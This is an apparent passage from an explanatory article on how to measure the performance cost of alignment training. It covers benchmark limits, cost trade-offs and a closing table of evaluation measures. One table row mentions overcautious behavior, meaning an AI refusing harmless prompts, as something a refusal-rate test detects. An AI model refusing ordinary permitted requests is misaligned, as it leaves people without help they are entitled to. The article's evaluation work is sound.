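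A test that gives the model more help than users do can make the alignment tax look smaller than it is for them. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, reports no significant difference on MMLU between the model after RLHF and its baseline. The test has 14,041 questions, enough to detect a loss of about a point. But the test prompts contained worked examples, which users rarely supply. The baseline was the language model Chinchilla with a long prompt that made it act as a chatbot, so the comparison also leaves out any loss the prompt caused.

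Abro and Tahir tried to repair damaged models without further training. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and used a singular value decomposition to separate the result into components of different strengths. They discarded the weaker components as probable noise and added the strongest to the original weights. On average, this recovered 81% of the losses on tests where the models had got worse, while the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

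The models could evidently have learned the new task without much of the damage. But the method needs the original weights, so it doesn't show that the fine-tuned models still had the abilities in usable form. The experiments also tested only ordinary fine-tuning on subjects such as medicine, and alignment training may cause losses that are harder to separate from what the model was supposed to learn.

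### The tax as a cost

Leike distinguishes between lost performance, development costs and deployment delays, and a method can reduce one by increasing another. Sun, Zhang and colleagues measured the training time of three approaches. Plain supervised safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes. Their own method, which removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with general abilities, took 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in general training data took 4 hours 5 minutes, and the extra time didn't reliably help. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the IFEval score fell from 64.33 to 57.30 with plain training, to 53.42 with the general data and to 63.03 with their method.

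The fastest alignment training can cause the largest loss in performance. On eight GPUs, Huang and colleagues needed 10 minutes to train on DirectRefusal and 15 on SafeChain, but DirectRefusal lowered reasoning accuracy by 24 points more than SafeChain did.

Alignment can also use extra resources each time someone runs the model. The prompt that Askell and colleagues tested filled most of the model's context window, leaving only about 1,500 of its 8,192 tokens for everything else. They freed that space by training the model to behave as if the prompt were there. People who compared the two versions preferred the one with the actual prompt about 53% of the time, so removing the prompt may have slightly lowered quality.

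*Alignment Pretraining* started alignment earlier, by adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the pretraining text. Average performance on seven benchmarks fell by at most 4 points. A full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, but adding the documents only during the last tenth of training kept most of the benefit, so a developer wouldn't have to retrain a model from scratch.

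Leike suggested expressing lost performance as extra computation, but the result depends on whether the model can solve a problem on a later attempt after failing on the first. Suppose a model solved 60% of a set of problems before alignment training and solves 50% after it, and a program can recognize correct solutions. If each new attempt at a failed problem has a 50% chance of success, the model needs second attempts on a fifth of all the problems to get back to 60%, so the tax is 20% more computation. If the model fails at the same problems every time, no number of attempts will help, and the tax is infinite.

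The same 10-point loss can therefore be minor or permanent, and the accuracy figures alone don't show which. The calculation works well for code and mathematics, but for an essay, only another imperfect judge can pick out the successful attempt.

### Limits of benchmarks

Many benchmarks have become too easy to reveal small losses in ability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* describes a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were close together. If a model scores 98% both before and after alignment training, it may have lost abilities that only harder questions would reveal. The survey also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

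Test questions also leak into training data. This can hide a loss in a before-and-after comparison even when both versions of the model have seen the same questions, because the model may still recite memorized answers after it has become worse at working out new ones. Leaks in the alignment data can also raise the score after training and offset a real loss. Questions written after both training stages avoid both problems but take more work to produce.

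The most serious objection is that none of the five tests that Kim and colleagues used grades the quality of open-ended writing, although people often ask models for translations, summaries or a page of advice. An IFEval prompt may call for a summary, but the test checks only requirements such as length. Stable accuracy on such tests is therefore good evidence that alignment training preserved a model's ability in mathematics or coding, but weak evidence that it preserved the quality of its prose. BLEU and ROUGE at least score open-ended writing, though badly, so an evaluation that replaces them with accuracy tests also needs human comparisons of the outputs.

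### The measures compared

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU and ROUGE | Collapsed output, large changes in wording | Small factual errors, good paraphrases | Very low once references exist |
| Human comparison | Losses that raters can see | Errors that need expertise or long checking | High |
| Model judge | Many of the same losses | Losses masked by a style the judge likes | Low to moderate |
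| Accuracy on checkable tasks | Lost knowledge, reasoning or coding | Quality of open-ended writing | Low once the test exists |
| Running code or queries | Programs that give wrong results | Errors outside the test cases, poor readability | Moderate, with test data to prepare |
| Loss on held-out text | Small changes in general prediction | Whether the change was intended, rare skills | Very low |
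| KL divergence from the starting model | Any change in predictions on the tested text | Whether the model got better or worse | Very low, with access to both models |
| Variety of outputs | Repetitive or narrow answers | Whether the answers are good | Low, with several samples per prompt |
| Calibration | Confidence that no longer matches accuracy | Lost ability, if confidence falls with it | Low |
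| Refusal rate on harmless prompts | Overcautious behavior | Poor answers, failure to refuse harmful requests | Low |
| Recovery with examples or light fine-tuning | Ability that the usual test hides | What users experience without such help | Low with examples, moderate with fine-tuning |
| Extra computation to regain the old score | The practical price of a loss | Losses that the chosen score doesn't register | Moderate to high |
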